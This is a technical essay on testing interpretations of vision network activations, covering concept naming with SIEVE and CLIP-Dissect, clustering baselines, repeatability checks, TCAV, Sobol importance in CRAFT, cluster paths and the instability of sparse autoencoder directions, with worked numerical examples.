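Discarding the names with below-average rates raises the average even if none of the names improve. If four names have rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, the average is 60%. Dropping the lower two raises it to 85%. Any method would benefit from this, including CLIP-Dissect, and it is unclear from the paper whether the other methods' names were filtered the same way.

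Without verification, SIEVE's lead over CLIP-Dissect shrinks from 28 percentage points to 15. That version still leaves out channels without a clear preference, which are probably the hardest to name. The paper has no results for clustering without either kind of discarding, so readers can't tell how much of the lead comes from better names.

Ji and colleagues also don't report how many channels and names SIEVE discards. A method that kept one excellent name and discarded a thousand others would have a nearly perfect rate but explain almost nothing about the layer. The share of channels left without a name should appear next to the result, like the share of images left unclustered.

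The same generated images are also used to filter the names and to calculate the final rate, which favours names that scored well by chance. With 20 images, for example, a name with a true rate of 60% could easily measure 50% or 70%, and the filter is more likely to keep it if it measures 70%. Calculating the final rate from new images for the names that pass the filter would remove this advantage.

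On another measure in the paper, SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect score almost the same. Each output in the final layer has a known class label, so the researchers could compare the names with the correct answers. With the same list of names, the average similarity was 0.791 for SIEVE and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect. With a different list, CLIP-Dissect was slightly ahead, at 0.794 to 0.785. SIEVE may still help more in the second-to-last layer, where channels have no correct labels, but this comparison doesn't support a large general improvement.

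Discarding names is still reasonable in practice, because someone who wants to interpret a channel is better off with no name than with "small round beards". Filtering makes the remaining names more trustworthy, but it also makes their average rate a poor basis for comparing methods.

### What a high activation rate leaves open

SIEVE generates images only from the name under test, so it can't show that other things leave the channel inactive. A channel that responds to every dog would have a high rate for "curly dense coat", and so would a channel that responds only to curly fur. To distinguish them, one would also have to generate images of smooth-haired dogs and check whether they activate the channel.

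The image generator can also add things that the name doesn't mention. Asked for a zebra, it will probably put the animal on grass. Three sets of images would separate the two explanations:

| Generated images | If the channel responds to stripes | If the channel responds to grass |
|---|---|---|
| Zebras on grass | High rate | High rate |
| Zebras on concrete | High rate | Low rate |
| Grass without animals | Low rate | High rate |

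A low rate doesn't always mean the name is wrong, because the generator may draw the concept in a way the network has never seen. Ji and colleagues found signs of this in a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images. The generated images didn't look much like views from above, and SIEVE's rate was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary scenes. CLIP-Dissect's rate fell too, from 56.9% to 43.2%. It helps to look at some of the generated images before rejecting a name.

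The same test could work for a group of images by counting how many generated images fall in the group, instead of checking whether a channel exceeds a threshold. For a group named "striped animals", the control images could show plain animals and striped furniture. If the striped animals fall in the group and both kinds of control image fall outside it, the name has passed a much harder test than matching the group's most central pictures.

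## Testing whether a group is an artefact of the method or the images

A group's name can predict new members well even if the group reveals nothing about what the network learned. For example, almost any method of comparing images might group underwater photographs together, because they are mostly blue. A group can also depend on a random starting point, or on where an algorithm happened to divide a continuous range. Four checks help to rule out these explanations.

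| Check | What to do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Group again with another seed and another half of the images | No group in the repeat overlaps the original much more than chance would |
| Untrained network | Run the same analysis on a network with random weights | The untrained network produces a group that overlaps about as well as the repeat does |
| Simple image properties | Group colour histograms or raw pixels | A colour or pixel group overlaps about as well as the repeat does |
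| Separation | Look for a gap between the group and its neighbours | Images are about as common at the boundary as inside the group |

The images in a group that fails a test may still have similar activations, but there is less reason to believe that training produced the similarity or that the group has a natural boundary.

### Repeating the grouping

Groups from two runs have no shared labels, so each group has to be matched with the group it overlaps most in the other run. The Jaccard overlap is the number of images in both groups divided by the number in at least one. If the groups contain 40 and 50 images and share 30, they contain 60 different images, so the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5.

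Groups found in separate halves of the images can't overlap, because the halves share no images. One solution is to set aside a third set of images, assign each of them to one group from the first half and one from the second, and calculate the overlap on that set.

Whether an overlap of 0.5 is high depends on the sizes of the groups. Among 10,000 images, two unrelated groups of 40 and 50 share 0.2 images on average, so an overlap of 0.5 is far above chance. But two random groups of 9,600 images each share about 9,216, an overlap of 0.92. Shuffling the group memberships and repeating the match shows how much overlap to expect by chance.

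A low overlap can also come from a group splitting cleanly in two. If a group of 40 splits into two groups of 20, each has an overlap of 0.5 with the original, the same as in the example above. The two cases differ in the share of the smaller group that lies inside the larger one, which is 100% for the clean split and 75% for the groups of 40 and 50.

K-means results depend on the random seed. HDBSCAN has no random start, so repeating it is useful only with different images. Changing the algorithm is a harder test. On the same image segments, Ghorbani and colleagues typically got 30 to 70 groups from affinity propagation, but set k-means to produce 25.

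Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured how well groupings agreed between different algorithms and between runs of one algorithm on random subsets of the data. They used tables of data such as plant measurements and gene activity, not images. Their measure was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Different algorithms mostly scored around 0.5. Across random subsets, k-means with carefully chosen starting centres was among the most consistent algorithms, and single-linkage clustering was the least consistent. HDBSCAN also builds its tree by single linkage, but it first adjusts the distances for density, so it may not share this weakness. No algorithm was the most consistent on every table, so it is worth running the test on one's own activations.

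A stable grouping can still be wrong, because repeating the analysis detects accidents of sampling but not errors that occur in every run. In one breast cancer dataset, the groups were moderately stable even though none of the methods Gan and colleagues tried recovered the known types after reducing the number of dimensions.

One can also retrain the network itself with another seed. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) reports that different training runs with the same data and loss give similar clustering. A group missing from the second network may still describe the first one correctly, so retraining tests how widely a finding applies.

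### Directions that change with the seed

Sparse autoencoders need the same check because they also start from random values. In the largest recent test, described in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from the language model GPT-2, changing only the starting values. Each autoencoder learned 16,384 directions. They counted a direction as found again if another autoencoder had one with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

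About 52% of the directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share to around 8%, where it levelled off. An autoencoder with the ordinary sparsity penalty had almost no unstable directions, but it reproduced 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the Top-K version in the main experiment.

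The unstable directions mattered less. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable directions as stable ones to allow for how rarely the unstable ones were active.

As a set, though, the unstable directions covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't simply noise. For example, one run might return (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might return (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) and (⅓, −⅔, ⅔). No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so none counts as found again, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. In such a case, researchers can report that the layer uses this space, but they have no good reason to name the individual directions.

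These figures may not apply to convolutional layers, but the test works for any network because it needs only the learned directions. The runs must have different initial values, and using different images for each run as well would make the test stricter than it was for GPT-2.

Chance matches are also likely when there are many directions or groups. Comparing 300 groups with 50 possible properties means 15,000 comparisons, so a test that is wrong 1% of the time would produce about 150 false matches. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem in another language model, Pythia-70M. The method gives each autoencoder entry an artificial copy that has similar correlations with the other entries but no link of its own to the label. It keeps the entries that help to predict the label clearly more than their copies do. For positive and negative film reviews,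 it kept 129 of 512 entries, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Some of the other entries could still be real but unrelated to sentiment, such as an entry for punctuation, although Enkhbayar describes them as noise or spurious correlations. For groups of images, a simpler precaution is to name the groups using half of the images and test the names on the other half.

### The same analysis on an untrained network

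A layer with random weights still produces similar activations for similar images. *When CNNs Meet Random RNNs* (2020) cites a 2011 finding by Saxe and colleagues that some combinations of convolution and pooling respond to patterns of a particular fineness, wherever they appear, without any training. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021) uses the activations of an untrained ResNet-50 to locate objects. It suggests this works because backgrounds tend to have less texture than objects, and repeatedly replacing negative values with zero switches off the smoother regions. This would fit the finding that localisation got worse in networks with fewer stages.

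An outline that follows a dog doesn't show that the network has learned anything about dogs. In *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) measured how much training adds to the outlines from NAVE, which groups the positions in an image. They used VOC07, a collection of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. They counted an image as a success if the box around one of NAVE's regions and the box around an object shared more than half of their combined area. The table gives the percentage of successes with five groups.

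| Source of the regions | Score on VOC07 |
|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, trained on ImageNet | 68.7 |
| Same network, untrained | 45.2 |
| Same network, trained on STL-10 | 44.2 |
| Same network, trained on chest X-rays | 42.8 |
| Plain image segmentation (SLIC) | 43.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 52.1 |

(Another table in the paper gives 42.2 for plain segmentation.)

The test picks whichever region best fits an annotated object, so every score is higher than it would be if the method had to find the object by itself. The differences between trained and untrained networks are therefore more informative than the scores. Training the transformer on ImageNet added 23.5 percentage points. Training it on the small STL-10 collection or on X-rays added nothing, so a trained network can fail this check too.

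The ResNet-50 result is harder to interpret because the paper has no score for an untrained ResNet-50. The untrained transformer isn't a good substitute, since random convolutional filters respond to an image differently from random transformer layers. With five groups, the trained ResNet-50 scores 9 points above plain segmentation, but with three groups it scores 53.2, almost the same as the untrained transformer's 52.6. On COCO, another collection of photographs, it is well ahead with seven groups (60.0 to 45.5) but behind with three (45.4 to 49.4). A comparison at only one setting could support either conclusion.

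The transformer's lead over ResNet-50 may also be specific to this task. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* looked at whole images and found that transformers formed less distinct clusters than ResNets with similar performance.

Boubekki and colleagues ran NAVE 20 times on each of three versions of ResNet-18, using a photograph of a person in front of a car, and averaged the coloured maps. The person's outline didn't appear with the untrained version. It appeared with the version trained on ImageNet, whether NAVE used five or ten groups. With the version trained on STL-10, which has a class for cars but none for people, the outline was visible only with ten groups. This is what one would expect if training produced the outline, but Boubekki and colleagues show maps from an untrained convolutional network for only this photograph.

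*Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) compares an untrained convolutional network with the same network trained on videos to judge whether a picture and a sound belong together. In the trained network, videos of the same action often lay close together on a t-SNE map, and many channels matched a recognisable concept. The untrained network showed neither. This is consistent with the finding that random filters can locate objects, because separating a textured object from a plain background is much easier than grouping different videos of people playing the same instrument.

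An untrained baseline network is most important for checking groups that follow outlines, textures or backgrounds. It should have the same architecture as the trained network and use the same images, pooling and grouping settings, and the test should be repeated with several sets of random weights. Each group from the trained network should be compared with its best match in the untrained one. Comparing only the number of groups isn't enough, because two networks can each produce 100 groups with nothing in common.

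The same baseline shows that scores for automatic names can miss a problem that repeating the analysis reveals. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 language model, the share of stable directions fell sharply, but automatic explanations of the directions could still get high scores.

### Grouping by colour alone

An untrained network can show that a group doesn't depend on training, but not which property of the images produces the group. Colour is the easiest property to test. Dividing red, green and blue into four levels each gives 64 combinations. Each image can then be described by 64 numbers, the share of its pixels in each combination, and the same algorithm can group the images by these numbers.

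Suppose the network's group of underwater photographs has an overlap of 0.70 with the matching group from the repeat analysis, and 0.65 with a group based only on colour. The group fails the test, because colour alone reproduces it almost as well as repeating the analysis does. An overlap of 0.10 with every colour group would rule out overall colour as the main explanation, but not texture or the arrangement of colours.

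Raw pixels are a weaker test because they depend on where each object is in the picture, and most groups will pass for that reason alone. For groups of positions, SLIC segmentation serves a similar purpose to the colour histogram, and in the NAVE test it came close to the untrained transformer.

A group that fails the colour test may still depend on more than colour if blue and underwater scenes always occur together in the probe images. Adding photographs of blue cars and green underwater scenes would separate the two. If the green underwater scenes join the group and the blue cars don't, colour can't be the full explanation.

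### Scores based on distances between activations

Another way to assess groups is to calculate internal scores, which measure how compact and well separated the groups are. These scores don't require labels, a second network or a second set of images. Common ones are the silhouette, persistence and density-based clustering validation (DBCV).

The silhouette of one image is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

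where a is its average distance to the other members of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. Values near 1 mean that the image lies much closer to its own group.

The average silhouette can be high even when there are no gaps between groups. If images lie evenly along a line, k-means gives an average of about 0.63 with two groups and 0.56 with five. Lambert and colleagues reported 0.64 for five k-means groups of feature maps, only about 0.08 higher than the five-group figure for the line. The average for evenly spread data is usually lower in more dimensions, so a fair comparison needs random data with as many dimensions as the activations.

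Persistence comes from HDBSCAN's tree, so it suits groups of irregular shape. DBCV compares two density-adjusted distances for each group:

V = (separation − sparseness) / max(separation, sparseness).

Sparseness is the longest link needed to connect the group's members, and separation is the shortest link to another group. In the earlier example with seven values, the two trios had longest links of 0.05 and 0.06 and were 0.30 apart, so they score about 0.83 and 0.80. DBCV adjusts for density slightly differently from HDBSCAN, so the exact values would differ. The overall score weights each group by its size and counts unclustered items as zero, which gives (3 × 0.83 + 3 × 0.80) / 7 ≈ 0.70.

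All three scores use the same distances that formed the groups, so they can't show why the images are similar. A group of fifty nearly identical frames from one video would score very well on all three. The scores also depend on the preparation and the distance measure, so Tuononen and colleagues warn against using them to compare methods that differ in either.

The scores can also conflict for a single group. In the radio network, one group of six signals had a persistence of 0.00, the lowest possible, but a DBCV of 0.26, the highest of any group in that run. Six signals can lie close together by chance, so neither figure is a good reason to interpret the group.

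### Separate groups or a continuum

The rest of that run shows how grouping can behave when activations vary gradually. Tuononen and colleagues grouped 40,000 simulated signals by their activations in an early layer of the radio network DeepRx, using excess of mass and a minimum group size of five. They compared their revised preparation with the older method of Bäuerle and colleagues.

| | Older method | Revised method |
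|---|---|---|
| Signals in the largest group | 38,373 | 33,063 |
| Other groups | 2, with 6 and 7 signals | 7, with 5 to 14 signals |
| Unclustered signals | 1,614 | 6,885 |
| Persistence of the largest group | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| DBCV of the whole grouping | 0.056 | 0.014 |

In the older method's largest group, the signal-to-noise ratio had a mean of 7.5 decibels and a standard deviation of 10.1. The researchers had drawn this ratio uniformly from −10 to 25 decibels, a distribution with almost exactly that mean and standard deviation. So the group appears to contain noisy and clear signals in the same proportions as the whole collection, which leaves no more specific label for it than "signals".

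When they plotted the activations with UMAP instead, the signals formed a continuous path from noisy to clear. The revised preparation produced two paths that met where the noise was strongest. The researchers conclude that the layer's activations form a continuum, ordered mainly by signal-to-noise ratio, rather than separate groups. This is plausible because conventional receivers also adjust gradually to noise.

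UMAP is known for splitting continuous data into separate clusters, so an unbroken path is better evidence of a continuum than clusters would be of separate groups. The path also appeared in unpooled and unscaled activations from two later layers, so pooling and scaling probably didn't create it.

In the network's last block, running UMAP before HDBSCAN produced 1,176 groups with no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, HDBSCAN produced 139 groups, some of them at the noisy and clear ends of the signal range. Even those could be dense parts of a continuum rather than separate kinds of signal.

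Photographs can vary gradually, for example from close-ups of a dog to a distant dog in a field, and k-means can split them into groups anyway. One test is to place the images along the line between the centres of two neighbouring groups, divide the line into equal steps and count the images in each. If the counts are 90, 120, 60, 5, 2, 50, 110 and 80, there is a gap between the groups. If every step contains about 65 images, the algorithm has divided a continuous range. The test should use images that were not used to form the groups, because with thousands of channels, k-means can find a direction that separates the images it was fitted to by chance.

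Another test is to change the number of groups. If points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, k-means with two groups puts the boundary at 0.5. With three groups, the boundaries are at about 0.33 and 0.67, and the one at 0.5 disappears. A boundary at a real gap in the data is more likely to remain. Repeating the analysis with the same number of groups would not reveal that the boundary is an artefact, because k-means divides evenly spread points at nearly the same place every time.

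If the images form a continuum, it is more accurate to show examples in order along it, or to test how well the activations predict a measured property. Tuononen and colleagues trained models on DeepRx's activations to predict delay spread, a measure of how far a signal's echoes are spread in time. The models mostly predicted values near the average, so the activations probably contain little directly usable information about delay spread within the range tested.

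### Whether rejecting unfamiliar signals validates the groups

In the researchers' earlier comparison of the two methods, the unfamiliar signals had a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds, far beyond the 10 to 300 nanoseconds used to train the network. The researchers argue that these signals should fall outside the groups if the groups reflect what the network has learned. Each test set contained 4,790 signals.

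| Signals assigned to a group | Older method | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4,399 (91.8%) | 3,784 (79.0%) |
| Foreign | 745 (15.6%) | 2 (0.04%) |

They see this as indirect support for the revised groups. The test does show that foreign signals produce different activations and that the revised method can detect the difference. But because nearly all the clustered signals belong to one group, the test mainly measures where that group's outer edge lies. Merging all the groups into one would barely change the result, so the test can't support the way the method divides the signals.

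The revised method's advantage over the older one is also smaller than it appears from the foreign signals alone, because a stricter edge excludes more signals of both kinds. The average of the share of familiar signals inside the groups and the share of foreign signals outside them is 88.1% for the older method and 89.5% for the revised one. The revised method may still be better where accepting a foreign signal is a serious error, but a fairer comparison would adjust both methods to exclude the same share of familiar signals.

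Validating the division requires showing that the groups differ in a property that wasn't used to form them. The researchers list one such property, the share of transmitted bits that the network got wrong. In the older method's run, this error rate averaged 5.7% in the largest group and 6.7% and 4.0% in the two small ones. The standard deviation within each group was about as large as the average, and the small groups had only seven and six signals, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

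## Testing whether the network relies on what a group shows

A group can pass all four checks and still have no effect on the network's answers. Suppose a layer has three channels, for stripes, grass and outline, and the rest of the network calculates the score for "zebra" as

2 × stripes + 0 × grass + 1 × outline.

A zebra on a lawn produces (4, 9, 3), an empty lawn (0, 9, 0) and a zebra on concrete (4, 0, 3). The zebra on the lawn is closer to the empty lawn (a distance of 5) than to the other zebra (9), so a clustering algorithm would group the two lawn images. That group could reappear every time the clustering is repeated. But both zebra images score 11 and the empty lawn scores 0, because grass doesn't affect the score.

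Testing whether a network uses a property requires an intervention, which means changing the property and measuring how the output changes. One can change the activations or the image, or use a gradient to calculate the effect of a very small change.

### Removing a direction

To remove a group's property from the activations, one first needs a direction v of length 1 that represents the group, such as its centre divided by its length. Then

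a′ = a − (a · v)v

removes the part of the activation vector a that lies along v. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and an image produces (4, 2). The part along v has length 4, so removing it leaves (1.6, −1.2). If the class score is the sum of the two channels, it falls from 6 to 0.4. Adding a multiple of v to images without the property tests the opposite change.

A fall in the score proves little by itself, because any sufficiently large change to the activations will harm the network. Kowal and colleagues therefore compared group directions with random ones. For 50 ImageNet classes, they picked one group in each of four layers and subtracted increasing amounts of its direction. Accuracy fell faster than with random directions in all four networks they tested, two convolutional and two transformers.

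The random directions are a weak baseline because, in a layer with thousands of channels, a random direction is almost at right angles to nearly everything the layer produces. A group's centre is an average of real activations, so subtracting it also weakens whatever most images have in common. A harder test would compare the group's centre with the average of randomly chosen segments, or with the centre of a group from another class.

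### How TCAV measures sensitivity

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is a method from 2018 that asks whether a small step along a direction raises a class score. It has four steps:

1. Collect examples of a concept and a number of random images. The members of a group can serve as the examples.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The concept's direction v is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the examples.
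3. For each image of the class, calculate the sensitivity S = ∇g(a) · v, where ∇g(a) is the rate at which the class score changes with each activation.
4. Calculate the share of these images for which S is positive. This is the TCAV score.

If "stripes" has a score of 0.9 for zebras, a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score for 90% of the zebra photographs. A score near 0 means the step usually lowers the zebra score, and a score near 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect.

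TCAV uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 5. This can be misleading, for example at the last block of ResNet-50. Only averaging and one linear layer follow that block, so the gradient of a class score is the same for every image. Any direction, even a random one, therefore scores either 0 or 1 there.

A score needs to be compared with the scores of random directions for the same class and layer. Suppose a group named "stripes" scores 0.70 for zebras. Repeating the procedure ten times with random images in place of the group's members gives scores of 0.95, 0.15, 0.80, 0.90, 0.35, 0.75, 1.00, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.35. These average 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.31, and six of them are above 0.70, so the result is no evidence that stripes matter. If all ten had been between 0.63 and 0.67, chance would be unlikely to explain a score of 0.70,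 although the difference would still be small.

The usual procedure also repeats the run for the concept itself, using different random images each time, and applies a t-test. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the averages and their spread are worth reporting with the test result.

### Why TCAV scores vary between runs

The direction depends on which random images are used to train the classifier. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) warn that the same concept and network can score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Experiments with images, tables, text and combined image and text models gave roughly the same result.

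However, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew. The researchers attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose that of 100 zebra photographs, 50 have clearly positive sensitivity, 20 have clearly negative sensitivity, and 30 have a true sensitivity of zero. A more precise direction reduces the errors for those 30, but the errors still determine their signs. If the 30 have similar gradients, they switch sign together and the score jumps between 0.50 and 0.80.

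Averaging the scores of several independent runs reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. For a stable score, it is therefore better to split 2,000 random images into 20 runs of 100 than to use them all in one run. For a stable direction, such as one to be removed from the activations, it is better to use all 2,000 in one run. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend calculating that direction as the difference between the average activations of the examples and those of the random images, which is much faster than training a classifier.

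As with repeated groupings, a stable score can still mislead, for instance if all the striped examples also show grass.

### Importance in ACE

ACE, which groups segments cut from images of one class, ranks its groups by their TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the ranking on 1,000 new images. They assigned each segment to the most similar group, then added or deleted groups in order of importance, using random and reverse orders for comparison. Adding only the five most important groups recovered about 80% of the original accuracy. Deleting those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

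These orders control for the number of deleted groups but not for the area they cover. The important groups often show the object itself, which may fill more of the picture than a patch of asphalt does. Deleting an equal number of pixels each time would separate the effect of a group's importance from the effect of its size.

They also pasted segments from a class's four most important groups at random places on a blank image, making 100 such images per class. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras, the network gave the right label more than 80% of the time. For more than half the classes, it was right more than 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels. So for some classes, the network needs only patches of the right texture, even when they aren't arranged into an animal or object. This is stronger evidence than the ranking because the images lack the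 background and the overall shape.

### Importance in CRAFT

CRAFT describes each image as a sum of directions, so it can change the amount of one direction and leave the others alone. Fel and colleagues multiply every amount by a random factor between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and run them through the rest of the network. They repeat this many times and calculate the total Sobol index of each direction:

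index of direction i = E[Var(Y | all other factors)] / Var(Y),

where Y is the class score. The numerator is the average variation that remains in the score when every factor except i is fixed.

The index can show that a direction matters even when another can substitute for it. Suppose the zebra score is the larger of two values, stripes and outline, and both are 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the score at 1, so removing one at a time suggests that neither matters. With random factors, each has an index of 0.6, because each affects the score whenever the other is weaker. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction between stripes and outline.

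In a test on more than 100,000 images, the researchers then removed directions from the activations in order of importance, or started with none and added them in that order. The class score changed faster when they ranked the directions by Sobol index than by TCAV score. The test favours the Sobol index, though, because the index is also calculated by scaling the amount of each direction in rebuilt activations and measuring the class score. TCAV measures the effect of a tiny step from the original activations, so it may rank directions well for a different purpose.

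### Whether edited activations are a fair test

Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from (4, 2) left a negative activation of −1.2. If the layer replaces negative values with zero, the later layers never received a negative number from it during training. The score could then have fallen partly because the input was unfamiliar, rather than because the property was missing. Deleting part of a photograph causes the same problem, because the hole is a new feature. Fel and colleagues make a related objection to the fill colour around ACE's segments.

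Non-negative factorisation avoids the negative numbers because every amount and every entry of each direction is at least zero, so removing one direction leaves a sum that is also at least zero. The result can still be a combination that no photograph produces, such as fur without an animal's outline. Replacing an amount with its value from another real image, instead of with zero, is a milder edit but doesn't guarantee a natural combination.

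Another way to answer the objection is to compare the main edit with a control edit of the same size, which should do as much damage if strangeness is the cause. The baseball test on the activation atlas used patches of random noise for this reason. The comparison only works if the control is about as strange as the main edit, which is hard to show. TCAV largely avoids the objection by using only very small steps, but its result may not hold for a larger change, such as removing the stripes altogether.

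The most direct test is to edit the photograph realistically and run the whole network again. For example, a zebra repainted brown is still an image that the network could plausibly encounter. SIEVE's generated images serve the same purpose for names. Realistic editing is slow and can change more than intended, so it makes sense to use directions to find likely causes first, then check the most important ones with edited photographs. The edit also has to cover the part of the image that causes the feature to activate, which Han and colleagues found can be away from where the feature is most active.

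### Following an image through groups in several layers

Most of these tests examine one layer at a time. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, instead track which group an image belongs to across several layers. They form the groups by running k-means separately on the activations of each chosen layer. An image in group 2 of one layer, group 5 of the next and group 1 of the last has the path 2→5→1. The idea is that the network processes images with the same path in a similar way.

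The researchers tested this on a network with a known shortcut. They pasted a small coloured square at a random place in each photograph of a cat or dog. In 90% of cases, the square was red for a cat and blue for a dog. A small convolutional network trained on these images was right 96.5% of the time on test images with the same pattern. When the researchers randomised the colours, accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than guessing.

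The paths used four layers, with two groups in each of the first three and three in the last. Of 10,000 images, all but three followed one of these paths:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Colour of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue in 4,576 |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red in 4,567 |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Many colours |

The paths split by colour more cleanly than by animal. Someone who didn't know about the squares would probably notice them in the pictures for each path. It is also easy to misname a group. In the table, the first three groups in the red path also contain the images with other colours, so "not blue" is a better name for them than "red".

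Randomising the colours showed that the network relied on the squares. The paths show only that colour and activations occur together, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe them as correlational rather than causal. Two other methods supported the result. The nearest neighbours of an image with a red square mostly had red squares, and maps of the most influential pixels concentrated on the red and blue squares.

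### Purity and agreement

The purity of a path is the share of its images that belong to its most common class. The overall purity is an average weighted by the number of images on each path. For the paths in the table, it is (4,526 + 4,531 + 431) / 9,997, or about 0.95. Kroeger and Bindschaedler report 0.96 for test images with the usual colours and 0.54 for those with random colours.

These figures are almost identical to the network's accuracy, 96.5% and 54%. Such a match is expected if the paths mainly reflect the network's predictions, since the last of the four layers is its output. Purity therefore adds little evidence here. Counting the colours on each path is more informative, because the colours are neither the label nor the prediction.

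Agreement measures whether an image keeps its path after a change. It is the share of layers in which the image stays in the same group, so 2→5→1 and 2→3→1 have an agreement of two thirds. The researchers measured it on a network that sorts CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, into bald, black, blond, brown and grey hair. Mild noise left agreement at 97% or more. With stronger noise, agreement fell to 90% while accuracy was 93%. (This accuracy appears to be the share of predictions that stayed the same, because it starts at 100% and the network is right about only 87% of test images.)

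Shifting the portraits by up to 5% of their width and height reduced agreement to about 81% and accuracy to 91%. The researchers conclude that the network's internal processing is more sensitive to such changes than its predictions, so agreement could give an early warning of problems. But they clustered the convolutional layer's activations without pooling them, so the shift alone changes them. An image near the border between two k-means groups can also switch groups after a harmless change. Repeating the test with pooled activations would show how much of the drop in agreement comes from location.

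### How much faithfulness comes from the last layer

Faithfulness measures how well a path predicts the network's answer. The researchers train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict that answer from the path alone, and then test it on other images. For the hair-colour network, the result depends heavily on the last layer:

| Groups available to the random forest | Faithfulness |
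|---|---|
| Last layer only, 5 groups | 71% |
| Three earlier layers only | 78% |
| All four layers, 5 groups in the last | 81% |
| All four layers, 10 groups in the last | 88% |
| All four layers, 15 groups in the last | About 90% |

The last layer outputs one score for each of the five hair colours, and the network's answer is the colour with the largest score. Recording which score is largest would therefore give a faithfulness of 100%. Five k-means groups reach only 71% because they need not match the five answers. For example, they may split a common hair colour into confident and uncertain cases and merge two rare colours.

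The increase from 78% to about 90% comes entirely from describing the output in more detail. The added detail makes the path a better record of the answer but doesn't explain how the network reached it. The 78% figure is more useful, though it still includes a layer of 64 numbers just before the output. A fairer account would start with the earliest layer, report how much each later layer adds, and compare the total with the score from always guessing the network's most common answer.

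High faithfulness in an early layer would still not prove that the network relies on what a group shows. If blond people often appear in front of warm backgrounds, a group based on background colour can help the random forest predict "blond" even if the network ignores the background. One path in the study contained mostly dark-blond women against warm backgrounds, along with some brown-haired people whom the network had labelled blond. Another contained men with grey hair in formal suits. The researchers suggest that backgrounds and clothing influenced these predictions, but they didn't test this by changing either one.

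More groups also make the paths harder to inspect. Four layers with five groups each allow 625 paths, and increasing the last layer to fifteen groups allows 1,875. In practice, the portraits followed 131 paths, and the 40 most common covered about 93% of the portraits. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, 150,000 images followed 28,712 paths, and the 1,000 most common covered only 47% of the images. Nobody could inspect most of those paths, so the researchers had a language model name what distinguishes paths that differ in a single layer.

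The researchers also used rare paths to detect images unlike the training data. The average detection score (area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) was 0.97 for networks trained on faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, the best competing method scored 0.79. This version uses a different clustering method and reduces each layer's activations to six statistics, such as the mean and maximum, so its success doesn't validate the paths used for interpretation. They also chose the number of groups using images from a collection that supplies one of the seven tests, which may have improved the result somewhat.

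### From a suspicious group to a tested shortcut

The red and blue squares were an easy case because the researchers knew what to randomise. Usually, researchers have to get the idea from the group itself, as Bäuerle and colleagues did when a group of people holding fish led them to the tench photographs. Some groups in the final layer of the same network, ResNet-50 V2, also contained only fish in people's hands and none under water. Other researchers had reported the same pattern, which confirms that it exists in ImageNet, but none of this evidence shows that the network relies on the person to recognise the fish.

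Bäuerle and colleagues recommend combining their groups with TCAV or with maps of influential pixels. TCAV could use photographs of people without fish as examples and test whether shifting the network's activations in the direction that represents them raises the tench score. Editing photographs of people holding tench would be a more direct test. If removing the person lowers the tench score much more than removing an equally large piece of background, the network relies on the person. If the network also labels people with empty hands "tench", the person may be enough to produce the label.

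Ghorbani and colleagues made somewhat more progress with basketballs. ACE ranked players' jerseys above the ball as the most important group, and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey. In the pasted images, jersey segments seemed to be enough for the network to predict "basketball". These results support the idea that the network uses jerseys as a shortcut, but they don't show whether it would still recognise a ball lying alone on a floor.

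### Links between groups in different layers

The Visual Concept Connectome (VCC) extends TCAV to estimate how much a group in one layer contributes to a group in a later one. Kowal and colleagues take the segments in the later group and calculate whether a small step along the earlier group's direction would bring their later activations closer to the later group's centre. The strength of the link is the share of segments for which it would. (The printed formula appears to have the opposite sign, but this is how the text describes it.)

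In VGG-16, the groups for wheels and asphalt both contributed to the later group for wheels on the road. Such a link is more informative than a cluster path, which shows only that images pass through two groups in turn. But it still describes very small steps, and it inherits TCAV's variability. Chance matches are also a risk, because two layers with 20 groups each have 400 possible links.

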